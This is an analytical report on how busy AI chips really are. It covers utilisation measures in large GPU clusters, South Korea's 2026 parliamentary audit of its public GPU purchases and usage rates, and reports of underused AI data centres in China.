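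Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found another gap in the same Alibaba records. Of 40 million attempts to run a piece of work on a GPU, 52.7 per cent were given a place but never finished downloading files and setting up, so they were never ready to start. This share is less worrying because about four fifths of the attempts were batch work, such as generating data, and half had a declared length of 25 minutes or less. Among training jobs, 92 per cent did become ready.

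### Training speed against the rated maximum

Training keeps chips much busier than serving users does, but even in training, MFU is often well below the healthy range. Pedersen and colleagues found that it averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks in some of Nvidia's own large clusters. Only about a fifth of the workloads had MFU data, which left 80 per cent of the GPU-hours unmeasured. In a separate set of 608 training jobs on H100s, the average was 25.1 per cent. The largest of these jobs, with 5,888 GPUs each, reached about 14 per cent, but jobs with 1,024 GPUs averaged 35 per cent, so size alone does not explain the difference.

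Developers occasionally publish the figure for a single model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for the main stage of training on Nvidia's B300 chips when training ran smoothly, and 18 per cent once the slow periods after restarts are included. In a later stage, when the model learned to handle very long texts, the median fell to 7.7 per cent. Some of that fall is probably due to the formula, which leaves out the arithmetic for relating each token to earlier ones. That arithmetic was only about 2 per cent of the total in the main stage, but it grows quickly with text length.

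MFU can also be wrong because it depends on someone correctly calculating how many operations the model needs. One job on 288 of Nvidia's GPUs had a reported MFU of 54 per cent and appeared to be among the best in the fleet, but the chips' own counters indicated about 26 per cent. The training software's formula had overstated the size of parts of the model, and the correct formula gave 18 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues therefore propose a measure based only on the counters, which multiplies the share of time in which the matrix circuits are working by the chip's clock speed relative to its maximum. In laboratory tests it was usually within a few percentage points of the true MFU. On the 608 real jobs the average gap was about 6 points, partly because of faulty MFU formulas like the one above.

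These readings affect estimates of what an owner could train with a given number of chips. The estimate of 290,000 H100-days for a training run at the EU AI Act's threshold was based on an MFU of 40 per cent. At the 25 per cent that Nvidia's own researchers averaged, the same run would take about 470,000 H100-days. An official who assumed 40 per cent for a cluster that achieved 25 per cent would overestimate what it could do by 60 per cent.

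### Why chips wait and what operators could recover

Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, so they often wait for the network. On one Princeton job with 16 GPUs, the link between machines was full for two seconds at a time, and the GPUs stood idle for one second in every seven. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives rough figures for larger jobs. With 64 GPUs, the overhead from communication is 10 to 15 per cent. If engineers split a model into four stages that pass work along like an assembly line, gaps at the start and end of each batch add another 15 to 25 per cent. A faster network and better software reduce these losses, but spreading one task over many chips still involves some waiting.

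Some inefficiency comes from mistakes that are easy to fix once somebody notices them. A robotics team at Nvidia was training a model on 256 H100s and had accidentally left a debugging option on, which made the chips wait for a slow check every time they exchanged data. Turning it off raised the chips' efficiency 2.5-fold, the same gain as buying 384 more GPUs. The team found the fault only because it had just begun to measure efficiency.

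Chips that run chatbots wait mostly for memory, because they must read back everything stored about the conversation to produce each token. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that such a chip can be in use the whole time and still have a low MFU. It is hard to run a second job on the chip's idle units, because the chatbot fills nearly all the memory that job would need. A small model that needs little memory could in principle run alongside the chatbot, but Li and colleagues report that jobs sharing a GPU slow each other down unpredictably, a serious problem for a service that must answer quickly. Alibaba's users rarely share GPUs for these reasons, and Cast AI found sharing almost absent among its customers too. For now, chatbot services have to accept most of this lost capacity.

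Breakdowns take a smaller share. Together with maintenance, they took up 5.4 per cent of Chicago's GPU-hours, and slow periods after restarts cut Beam's training efficiency by about a seventh. Operators can shorten repairs, but some failures are inevitable when thousands of machines run for months.

Keeping enough chips for peak demand can lower utilisation substantially. Suppose a service needs 1,000 chips at its busiest hour and 600 on average, and its operator keeps another 200 in case a site fails. Average utilisation of the 1,200 chips is then 50 per cent, even if every chip works when needed. Cutting the fleet to 600 would raise utilisation, but the service would have to turn away users whenever demand exceeded that capacity.

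Alibaba lends out part of this reserve. A department gets a rebate for marking its GPUs as on standby, and low-priority jobs then use them until the department wants them back. Around midnight, standby GPUs provide up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and other jobs use 90 per cent of the time on offer. Returning a GPU takes 13 seconds on average. This works because Alibaba has many jobs that can stop at short notice, such as generating data or testing models. A company that runs only a chatbot may have no such jobs to run on its chips at night.

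Many jobs also need chips in a particular arrangement, which is one reason a large job can wait for days in a cluster with many idle chips. At one point Alibaba had enough idle A100s for eight jobs of 128 GPUs each. But large jobs run better when all their chips are connected to the same network switch, and none of the eight could be placed that way. A server can also run out of ordinary processor cores while some of its GPUs are idle. When Li and colleagues tested a request for eight GPUs and 128 processor cores on one machine, 28 per cent of the idle GPUs were unusable, compared with 5 per cent for a request for one GPU and eight cores.

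Operators can recover some of these scattered chips by moving small jobs onto the same machines. In a test on two months of past records, Alibaba's program for doing this reduced the number of partly filled machines by a fifth. It can't move 40 per cent of tasks because they are too important to the business to disturb. At Princeton, giving the scheduler better information would be an easier improvement. Users have to state in advance how long a job will take, and four fifths of them were wrong by a factor of two or more, so the scheduler was using inaccurate finishing times.

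Across the whole Alibaba fleet, the difference between 68 and 93 per cent is about 39,000 GPUs. Li and colleagues credit it to their system for low-priority jobs. But the 68 per cent is the share that high-priority jobs claimed in the same period, not a measurement from before the system existed, and some of the low-priority work would presumably have run anyway. According to Zhang and Liao, the AI video company Runway reports a gain of more than 20 percentage points from better control over which jobs start. In a simulation, Zhang and Liao's own method, which gives priority to the jobs most likely to become ready, cut the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready from 44 to 27 per cent. The simulation assumed that the order in which jobs start does not affect whether they become ready.

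Running ordinary computing jobs on the spare processors in a GPU server can also leave its GPUs less busy. Alibaba does this, and on the servers where those jobs dominate, the median streaming multiprocessor (SM) utilisation of training work was 10 per cent lower.

### Why none of these studies gives a national rate

These studies all describe the fleets of operators that chose to measure and publish. None uses a random sample of a country's chips, and the companies with the most chips publish the least. Cast AI has the widest sample, but it groups its results by cloud company, not country. It also measures only GPUs that customers have already rented, so it misses any that Amazon has but nobody is renting. To Amazon, meanwhile, a rented GPU is fully allocated even if the customer leaves it idle all year.

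The published figures measure different things, so their average, 41 per cent, is meaningless. Chicago's 73.5 per cent is a share of assigned hours, Princeton's 29 per cent is a share of computing units, and Nvidia's 20 per cent is a share of rated speed.

Even when everyone uses the same measure, a small sample can leave the national rate almost unknown. Suppose Norland has 100,000 accelerators in service, and careful studies of 5,000 of them find an average SM activity of 30 per cent. The national rate could be anywhere from 1.5 per cent, if all the others were idle, to 96.5 per cent, if they were all fully busy. To narrow that range, Norland would need readings from a random sample of operators, all taken in the same weeks and weighted by the number of chips each operator has. It would first need a list of operators and a count of their chips.

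It would also have to decide which stage to count from, such as delivery or entry into service. These studies cover only chips in service, so the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong would not lower the utilisation rates they report. If Norland had another 25,000 accelerators in crates, a true rate of 30 per cent for the chips in service would be 24 per cent for all the chips delivered.

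## South Korea's parliamentary audit of public GPUs

South Korea's government buys accelerators and lends them to researchers and companies, so its parliament can demand figures that outsiders could not estimate. In an audit every autumn, committees of the National Assembly collect documents from ministries and question officials. In the October 2026 audit, members of the science committee asked about the basis for the government's statement that the country would acquire 260,000 GPUs.

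The figures come from written answers by the Ministry of Science and ICT and by NIPA, the agency that runs its GPU purchases, not from a count by lawmakers. Choi Hyung-du, who obtained most of the figures, leads the opposition on the committee and had reason to pick the least flattering ones. But the ministry and NIPA had reason to make the programme look good, so their answers are probably right where they make it look bad.

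### Where the 260,000 came from

South Korea had about 2,000 H100s at the end of 2023, according to a news agency figure quoted in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (Lim, 2025). In its February 2025 plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, the government said domestic computing power was far too scarce for developing advanced models and aimed for 18,000 GPUs by mid-2026.

The targets then rose quickly. The science minister wanted 30,000 GPUs by early 2027, a target previously set for 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's article *Yoo Sang-im "Must Secure 15,000 GPUs Within the Year"*. On 20 August 2025 a new minister announced a target of 50,000 by 2030, according to the newspaper's article *Baek Kyunghoon*. Nine days later he moved that date forward by two to three years, according to its article *Minister Baek Kyung Hoon*.

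At the APEC summit in October 2025, the government announced a total of 260,000 GPUs, which it reached by adding companies' plans to its own target, which was still 50,000. The companies accounted for the other 210,000, or 81 per cent, with 60,000 for the internet company Naver and 50,000 each for SK Telecom, Hyundai Motor and Samsung. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (Han, 2026) reports that the ministry told Choi the companies had each announced a plan but had signed no agreement or commitment with the government.

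Choi also asked how many chips the companies would install each year. The ministry gave no figures, because the numbers were either undecided or trade secrets. SK Telecom plans to start services in phases from 2029, Hyundai has yet to work out the details, and Samsung expects to bring in its chips over several years. Only the government's 50,000 chips have a completion date, 2028.

The companies may still carry out their plans despite a low number in 2026, because Nvidia said it would give South Korea priority for the 260,000 GPUs up to 2030. But officials can't plan much around a total without dates. At the 2,090 watts per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply for Abilene, 260,000 B200s would need about 540 megawatts for the computers alone, and a grid planner has to know whether that demand will come in 2027 or 2030. Choi made a similar point after the audit, according to *최형두 의원 "GPU 확보보다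 활용 중요...예산·인프라 계획 점검"* (Park, 2026). He noted that the large AI data centres are not due to open until 2029 or 2030 and asked for one plan covering chips, buildings and electricity.

### The government's 50,000 by stage

The ministry said it had "secured" about 35,000 of its own 50,000 GPUs. It counts a chip as secured once it has signed a contract or placed an order, which is the second of the six stages between announcement and work. The following table is based on the ministry's breakdown, as given by Han.

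| Part of the 50,000 | Chips | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in 2025 | 13,100 | In service |
| For the sixth national supercomputer | 8,500 | Under construction |
| Bought in 2026, delivered by 8 October | 2,608 | Delivered, being installed |
| Bought in 2026, not yet delivered | 7,096 | Ordered |
| **Sum of the four rows** | **31,304** | |
| **Ministry's total for contracts and orders** | **about 32,000** | **Does not match: about 700 above the sum** |
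| The same total, partly converted to B200s | about 35,000 | |
| No contract yet | about 18,000 | Announced |

Rounding to the nearest thousand would give 31,000, so the ministry either rounded up or included several hundred chips missing from the breakdown. The gap is small compared with the difference between stages. The 13,100 chips in service are 37 per cent of the 35,000 the ministry called secured, and 5 per cent of the 260,000.

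Even the 13,100 chips are not all available to the public programme. The government's share of the 2025 purchase is 10,104, and the other 3,000 or so probably stay with the cloud companies that host the machines. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative*, an entry in the OECD's policy database (2026), identifies these companies as Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao.

For the 2026 purchase, the ministry signed contracts for 9,704 GPUs on 24 June with Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group. By 8 October the companies had received 26.9 per cent of them, and Samsung SDS had received none. They expected another 4,064 by the end of that month, which would have raised the share to 69 per cent. The last 3,032 were due in December and February. A lawmaker who asked the same question three weeks later could therefore have got a much higher figure, even if the ministry was managing the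 purchase no better.

The ministry reported that it had executed 79.8 per cent of the year's budget of 2.08 trillion won (roughly $1.6 billion) by the end of August. But the cloud companies had received only 1.04 trillion won, as an advance on 7 July, and NIPA was holding another 622 billion for later payments. The reported figure made the purchase look four-fifths complete, when the ministry had paid for half of it and the companies had barely a quarter of the chips. The ministry intends to pay the rest by the end of the year after checking deliveries, although some chips are not due until February. Critics want it to say what it will pay for chips that have not arrived.

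### 9,704 chips or 19,000

On 15 October, a day after Choi published his figures, the head of NIPA told the committee that the government had brought in 15,000 GPUs in 2025 and secured 19,000 in 2026 (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *NIPA "올해 GPU 1.9만장 확보…국산 AI 반도체 상용화 지원"*). The 2025 figure is 1,900 more than the ministry's 13,100, and the 2026 figure is almost twice the 9,704 in the contracts.

The 19,000 are B200-equivalents, as Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) made clear six weeks later. The 9,704 chips include 2,016 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation. The rest appear to be B300s, which Nvidia rates at 1.5 times the speed of a B200 for running models with low-precision numbers. The conversion then works out as follows:

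- 7,688 B300s × 1.5 ≈ 11,500 B200-equivalents
- 19,000 − 11,500 = 7,500 left for the Vera Rubin chips
- 7,500 ÷ 2,016 ≈ 3.7 B200s per Vera Rubin chip

That is plausible. Choi Ho (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, gives Vera Rubin's speed as 35 quadrillion operations per second. A B200 reaches 9 to 10 quadrillion with 4-bit numbers, so Vera Rubin should be 3.5 to 3.9 times as fast. For work that needs more than 4 bits per number, the B300's advantage over the B200 may be smaller or disappear, and the same purchase would be equivalent to fewer B200s.

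To reach 35,000, the ministry converted only the next-generation chips that have not arrived, which added about 3,000. If it had converted the whole 2026 purchase, as NIPA did, it could have claimed about 41,000.

Converting chip counts to B200-equivalents is reasonable when the chips differ this much, as the prices show. The 2025 purchase cost 1.46 trillion won for about 13,000 GPUs, or 112 million won each. The 2026 purchase cost nearly twice as much per chip, at 214 million won, but about the same per B200-equivalent, at 109 million won based on a total of 19,000 B200-equivalents. Counts become confusing when an official gives one in chips and another in B200-equivalents and calls both GPUs.

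### How busy the public pool was

NIPA started handing out the government's 10,104 chips in February 2026, about four months later than the schedule Asia Business Daily reported in May 2025 in *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*. Universities, companies and research institutes received theirs first, followed by national AI projects in April and the teams developing South Korea's own large models in August.

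The ministry reported that average use rose from 26.8 per cent in March to 51.5 per cent in September. Citing the news agency Newsis, Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* gives 51.8 per cent for September, a difference of 30 chips.

average number of chips in use = chips in the pool × rate of use

| Month | Rate | Average chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 26.8% | at most 2,710 |
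| September 2026 | 51.5% | 5,200 |
| September 2026, Telecompaper | 51.8% | 5,230 |

The March figure is an upper limit because the ministry had not yet handed out the whole pool. If it calculated the rate only for chips that users already had, fewer than 2,710 were in use.

An average usage rate of 51.5 per cent could mean that about 4,900 chips sat idle all month, or that every chip was in use half the time. In the first case, NIPA could give the idle chips to somebody else, while in the second it would have to get users to share. Telecompaper's headline suggests the first, but the rate doesn't show which is true. Part of the pool did sit idle for months. Of the chips the ministry had set aside for the model-building teams, 2,232, or 22 per cent of the pool, had not been used by August. NIPA then gave them to companies and researchers.

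According to Han, the first round took about six months to go from contracts to allocation, and another five months for use to reach roughly 50 per cent. South Korea's software industry association, KOSA, puts a GPU's useful life at three to five years, so those last five months were between 8 and 14 per cent of it.

KOSA warned in February 2026 that effective demand was too small for the number of chips the government was buying, Hwang reported for Digital Today. The association, which has an interest in the matter, also urged the government to become the first customer for Korean AI products and to shift spending from hardware to software and data, according to Venture Square's *KOSA, ‘공공부문 GPU 활용 전략 보고서’ 발간*. The vice-chairman of the government's AI strategy committee was more positive, telling Money Today (2026) that GPU supply had been the year's most effective measure and that founders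 who had struggled with cost and scarcity were now very pleased. The rise in use since March supports the committee's view, though half of the pool's capacity was still unused in September.

### The rental programme

The government also rents GPUs from private cloud companies and passes them on, mainly to businesses. This programme is separate from the pool and much smaller. Kim Woo-young, another member of the science committee, published its figures on 1 October, and Nam and Han (2026) reported them in *"정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백"*.

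| Rate of use | GPUs in 2025 | GPUs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 443 | 350 |
| 50–80% | 141 | 84 |
| 80% or more | 36 | 44 |
| **Total** | **620** | **478** |
| Lowest possible average | 16% | 16% |
| Highest possible average | 60% | 60% |

More than 70 per cent of the rental programme's chips were below 50 per cent in both years, but that doesn't establish that the programme was less busy than the pool, which was at 51.5 per cent. The bands don't show whether a chip in the bottom group was at 2 per cent or 49. If all the chips in that group were close to 49, the programme could have been busier than the pool, and if they were all close to zero, it was far less busy. The last two rows of the table give these limits. Kim could have settled the question by asking for the average, or for how many chips were below 10 per cent.

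The ministry did not explain how it calculates the rate, even when reporters asked. A rate below 50 per cent would be normal for a training job if it measures arithmetic performed, but disappointing if it measures the time the GPUs are in use.

### What the ministry replied

The ministry gave three explanations for the low rates. It said that users already had all the GPUs it had bought, so it had effectively none to spare. It added that research projects need chips at different times, so a chip can be idle for a while even when it is allocated to a user. It also told Choi that even skilled users reach rates of only 50 to 60 per cent.

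The first reply is accurate, but a high allocation rate is easy to achieve. The rate reaches 100 per cent when NIPA assigns the last chip, even if no one has logged in. For example, the 2,232 chips that the model-building teams had not used were allocated.

The second reply points to how the programme works. At the University of Chicago's research cluster, where the allocation rate was 77.7 per cent, a GPU becomes free for others as soon as a job ends. South Korea's programme assigns chips to projects, 215 of them, with an average of 47 chips each. If a team spends three weeks preparing data, its chips wait for it. South Korea's pool therefore looks better than Chicago's by allocation, while Chicago publishes no measure of how much its assigned chips work. (Chicago's is a university cluster rather than a government programme, so its users and aims differ as well.)

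NIPA could recover some of the idle time by running interruptible jobs on chips that a project isn't using, as Alibaba does with its standby GPUs. This would be harder across several cloud companies, and some users would object to other people's jobs running on machines that hold their data.

The third reply is the hardest to judge because the ministry did not say which measure of utilisation it meant. If 50 to 60 per cent is the practical limit, a pool at 51.5 per cent is almost as busy as it can be, and buying more chips makes sense. But the limit depends on the measure. A training run that achieved 50 to 60 per cent of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate would be doing excellently, but if the ministry meant the share of time in which a chip does anything at all, a well-organised team should do much better.

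Some of the shortfall may come from a lack of skilled staff. Running a job on many chips takes people who can split up and schedule the work, and small firms and university laboratories often have none. In a 2023 government survey, 2,354 South Korean AI companies rated the shortage of AI staff 4.25 out of 5 as a business problem and the shortage of computing infrastructure 3.62, according to Nam and Han. The survey predates the purchases, so it can't show whether staff shortages caused the low rates in 2026. The ministry said only that it was still looking into the causes.

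### Taking back idle chips

On 26 November 2026, NIPA announced a rule for its 2027 GPU distribution. If a user's utilisation rate stays below 20 per cent for two months in a row, NIPA will ask for an explanation and hold a review, and may then take the GPUs back and give them to someone else. Before distribution, it will also check whether applicants have training data and staff to run the GPUs (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*).

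The threshold is well below the September average, so the rule targets neglected chips rather than ordinary inefficiency. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,104 chips run at 10 per cent and NIPA moves them to users who run them at 50 per cent. On average, 400 more chips would be in use, raising use of the whole pool by about four percentage points. That gain would be useful, but only about a sixth of the increase between March and September.

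A user could also get around the rule. If NIPA measures time in use, a team can keep its chips by running a pointless program for five hours a day. A team at 15 per cent one month and 21 per cent the next would also keep its chips. Measuring how much of each chip's capacity is used would make the first trick harder, and averaging over three months would deal with the second. The review protects honest users whose work comes in bursts, such as a laboratory that spends two months collecting data before it trains a model. But it will take time, so a chip could be nearly idle for two months plus several weeks.

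### More chips in 2027

NIPA expects to have 16,832 chips for public use in 2027, equivalent to 23,688 B200s. Subtracting the existing pool leaves 6,728 chips from the 2026 purchase, or 69 per cent of the number contracted. The cloud companies will probably use the rest, as they did in 2025.

The B300s are due to enter service in January and the Vera Rubin chips in March and June. The B300s would then start six to seven months after the June contracts, much as in the first round, and some of the Vera Rubin chips would start about a year after. Edaily reported that some of the chips had reached the country by late November, slightly before the date NIPA had given parliament.

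Some of the new chips are already doing useful work between delivery and regular service. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* that NIPA offered 480 B300s for free from 30 October to 11 December to test whether they run properly. Each project gets one to four servers with eight chips each. These 480 chips count as in service only if the ministry includes trials.

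The government's draft budget for 2027 raises spending on AI computing from 2.08 to 3.85 trillion won. Choi says the money would pay for 10,000 next-generation GPUs, though Nam and Han note that it also covers the rental programme. These chips could cost up to 385 million won each, more than three times as much as those of 2025. But if they are as fast as Vera Rubin, the price per B200-equivalent would again be around 110 million won.

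Whether the government has met its target of 50,000 will depend on the unit it uses. With 10,000 more chips, it would have contracts for about 42,000, which is 8,000 short. In B200-equivalents, it would have roughly 70,000, well past the target. In 2025, the minister promised 50,000 GPUs without naming a model, so officials could later defend either count.

Choi asked the government to publish separate figures for chips contracted, delivered and in operation. NIPA's November plan partly met this request by giving starting dates for each type of chip. Publishing all three figures regularly in a table would take the ministry very little extra work, since it already collected the numbers for the audit.

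### Chips the audit didn't reach

No outside method would have found most of what the ministry disclosed. The pool of 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s equals about 20,000 H100s, or 0.1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which is smaller than the margin of error in any estimate based on sales. Cloud catalogues don't list quantities, and satellite images can't distinguish public chips from private ones in the same building. Only the buyer knew when the chips were due, how much it had paid, and that 2,232 of them were waiting for users who had not started.

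The ministry's documents cover its own purchases, but other parts of the government get computing power elsewhere. Samsung SDS supplies H100s and B300s to a separate state programme for AI researchers from July 2026 to March 2027, according to Lee Jae-sung (2026), in *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구 지원 서비스 개시...'B300' GPU 제공*. The interior ministry plans to use GPUs in a Samsung SDS data centre through a dedicated line. It considered installing its own but concluded they would be expensive and often idle when demand fell, according to Choi Ho (2026), in *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속*.

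The 260,000 figure also excludes accelerators that are not GPUs. The government lends companies Korean-made NPUs, chips designed mainly for running trained models, and allocated 201 of them in 2025. Of these, 26 were running a live service, while users of 89 were still converting their models to work on the chips. The number of NPUs is tiny, but excluding them will matter more if South Korea succeeds in replacing some of its Nvidia chips with them.

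Adding these programmes together could count some chips more than once. Samsung has announced 50,000 GPUs of its own. Its subsidiary Samsung SDS hosts some of the government's chips, rents others to the research programme and will serve the interior ministry. It also belongs to the consortium building a national AI computing centre, due to open at the end of 2028. One chip in a Samsung building could therefore appear in the company's plan, in a ministry's list of rented capacity and in the national centre's total. To prevent this, the government would need to know which chips each programme uses, but it does not yet have even a yearly number for the companies' 210,000.

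## Reports of unused data centres in China

China has not published figures like those South Korea's ministry gave to parliament, so outsiders know about its idle AI data centres mainly through reporters. The best-known account is Caiwei Chen's March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*. Chen reported that investors had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and completed at least 150, and that up to 80 per cent of the newly built capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

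The Chinese government publishes totals for AI computing power, and these have kept growing fast. They cover installed capacity but don't include how much of it is used.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Chen's article attributes the 80 per cent figure to two Chinese news outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The figure is the top of a range ("up to") and covers only "newly built" capacity.

Later reports give similar figures. Reuters found in July 2025 that use was as low as 20 to 30 per cent, according to a summary by Developing Telecoms. The business blog 偏科声 (2026), in *囤卡三年* ("Three years of hoarding cards"), puts average use at about 30 per cent in China's AI data centres and at 10 to 22 per cent in new clusters of Chinese-made chips in smaller cities. It also reports that some clusters of Chinese chips are 70 to 80 per cent idle. These figures may all come from the same few estimates,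 since 70 to 80 per cent idle is equivalent to the 20 to 30 per cent use that Reuters reported, and the blog credits its average only to "several" research institutions.

The reports also do not define "used". At an industry meeting in November 2026, Zheng Zheng of a Shanghai computing network company listed three measures: the share of capacity installed in racks, the share allocated to customers, and the share doing productive work. Suppose a centre has room for 1,000 chips and has installed 600. Customers have rented 420 of those, and 210 are working on average. A reporter could correctly call the centre 40, 58 or 79 per cent unused.

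Nor does the 80 per cent apply to the whole country. If new local centres held a fifth of China's AI computing power and 80 per cent of that was idle, while a tenth of the rest was idle, the national figure would be 24 per cent. (These shares are invented, because nobody has published the real ones.)

The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) cites another low figure, from a report by the State Information Centre, a government research body. The report found a rate of use below 5 per cent for central processing units, the ordinary processors in any server, in machines that organisations keep for themselves. The figure does not cover AI chips. Its similarity to Cast AI's 5 per cent, which is for GPUs used by customers of American clouds, is a coincidence.

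Better support for Chen comes from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. In its 2025 report *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, CAICT wrote that the load on AI data centres varied widely, and singled out those that local governments and state-owned investors had led. It gave no national rate, but a state institute has little reason to exaggerate problems in state projects.

Company accounts also suggest that some computing capacity is going unused. Qunxing, a toy maker that moved into AI computing in 2025, earned 53 million yuan in revenue from it that year and made a gross loss of 15 million. Hongbo, which prints lottery tickets, saw its computing revenue fall 91 per cent in the first half of 2026. That fall overstates the change in demand because much of Hongbo's 2025 revenue came from a single project booked all at once. Accounts are stronger evidence than an interview, but 偏科声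 picked these companies because they were in trouble.

Journalists are good at finding out why a data centre is empty, because the people who built it can explain what went wrong. Their reports are a much weaker guide to how many are empty, because journalists go where they have heard of problems and full data centres are less newsworthy.

### What the official totals add up

China's older totals covered all kinds of computing. *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (刘, 2024) puts the combined speed of data centres in use at 246 EFLOP/s in June 2024, where one EFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second. Just over 76 EFLOP/s of this was "intelligent" computing, the official term for AI computing. A 2023 government plan aimed for more than 300 EFLOP/s by 2025, with 35 per cent of it, or about 105 EFLOP/s, for AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives a total of 280 EFLOP/s for the end of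 2024, including 90 EFLOP/s for AI.

The later totals cover only AI computing and are far larger. The newest is 2,592 EFLOP/s for the end of September 2026 (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*).

| Date | All computing, EFLOP/s | AI computing, EFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 246 | over 76 |
| December 2024 | 280 | 90 |
| June 2025 | – | 789 (from the growth rate) |
| September 2025 | – | 1,054 (from the growth rate) |
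| December 2025 | – | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | – | 1,880 |
| June 2026 | – | 2,185 |
| September 2026 | – | 2,592 |

The reported totals imply that China's AI computing power grew almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, which is more than it can have installed in six months. The number format probably changed. 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) specifies that the June 2026 total is for 16-bit numbers. The earlier totals were probably for 32-bit numbers. An H100's rated speed is about 15 times as high for 16-bit numbers as for 32-bit ones, so changing the format could multiply the reported total without any new chips. If the format did change, the later totals can't show whether China met its target of 300.

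AI computing grew by 51 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, oddly fast compared with the 16 to 19 per cent in each quarter of 2026. The September figure comes from the industry ministry and the December one, reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the National Data Administration, so the two bodies may count slightly different things.

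CAICT's white papers on computing power use a method based on sales. For each of the past six years, the institute multiplies the number of AI servers shipped by the average rated speed of a server that year, then adds up the results:

AI computing power = sum over six years of (AI servers shipped × average speed per server)

If buyers take 10,000 servers of 2.5 PFLOP/s one year and 10,000 of 8 PFLOP/s the next, the total is 25 + 80 = 105 EFLOP/s (1 EFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s), whether the servers are running or still in boxes.

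The ministry probably counts computing power differently from the institute. In the white paper for 2020, which CSET translated, the institute put total computing power at 135 EFLOP/s and the AI share at over 40 per cent, or at least 54 EFLOP/s. If the ministry's AI figure of 76 EFLOP/s for June 2024 were on the same basis, AI computing power would have grown by only about two fifths in three and a half years, during an AI boom. The ministry's total of 246 EFLOP/s covers data centres "in use", which suggests that the ministry starts from facilities rather than sales. That method would exclude servers in storage but still count every server in a data centre that is open but barely used.

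Despite these doubts, the total is of a believable size. If the 1,590 for December 2025 also uses 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million

Epoch AI estimated 1.1 million for the same date without smuggled chips, and 1.8 million with its middle estimate of smuggling. The official figure falls between the two, but it would include older chips and foreign-owned machines in China, which Epoch AI's estimates would exclude.

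*China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026) compares China's total computing power with that of its machines in the Top500, a voluntary list that ranks scientific computers by their speed on 64-bit numbers. Hardly any commercial AI cluster in any country is on that list, so the comparison makes China's total sound more mysterious than it is.

A total of rated speeds also doesn't show how the chips are divided among centres. A hundred centres of 100 PFLOP/s each add up to 10 EFLOP/s, about the rated speed of one cluster of 10,000 H100s. According to CAICT, training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of that size with high-end chips, while a centre of around 100 PFLOP/s can train small models, adapt existing ones or run them. China could therefore add 10 EFLOP/s to its total by building small centres without gaining any ability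 to train a leading model.

### Why the new centres stood empty

Many of the centres were built because officials and companies could benefit from the projects without finding customers. Chen describes a system in which local officials advance their careers through projects that show quick results, and AI data centres became attractive as the property market declined. 偏科声 quotes an estimate that governments and their investment companies made up about 35 per cent of the investors. Companies could also gain on the stock market. Hongbo's share price rose almost 600 per cent in 2023 after it announced an AI computing business with Nvidia's cooperation.

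Operators' inexperience made the problem worse. Six months before Chen's article, Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) reported Chinese media findings that operators had built too much, overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work. A firm that has only run ordinary servers may be able to install GPUs, but keeping thousands of them working on one training job is much harder.

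Location is one cause of unused capacity. Since 2022 the government has encouraged data centres in western China, where electricity is cheap, to serve customers in the east. More than 70 per cent of the demand for high-end computing is around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities near Hong Kong, according to 偏科声, and limited bandwidth and slow response times keep customers there from using western sites.

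Distance explains only part of this. Urumqi in the far west is about 3,300 kilometres from Shanghai, so a signal through optical fibre needs at least 33 milliseconds to go there and back. That is too long for some financial trading, but a chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer would not notice. Real connections are slower because cables take detours and links get crowded, and moving large files to a distant site can be expensive. A remote site is suitable for training, where no user is waiting, if its cluster is large enough, but many clusters were too small.

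Mixed hardware is another obstacle. Developers usually write AI software for Nvidia's chips and have to adapt it before it will run on Huawei's. A centre that bought several makes can't easily combine them for one job, because the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also attributes idle low- and mid-range capacity to software compatibility problems, poor scheduling and weak coordination between sellers and buyers.

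Demand changed while the centres were being built. Investors had expected hundreds of companies to train their own large models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download in January 2025, many companies had less reason to try. Others could pay an AI company to run a model for them. Prices for this fell 84 per cent between March 2023 and October 2026, according to an index quoted by 偏科声. Meanwhile, the largest customers, such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, were building their own clusters.

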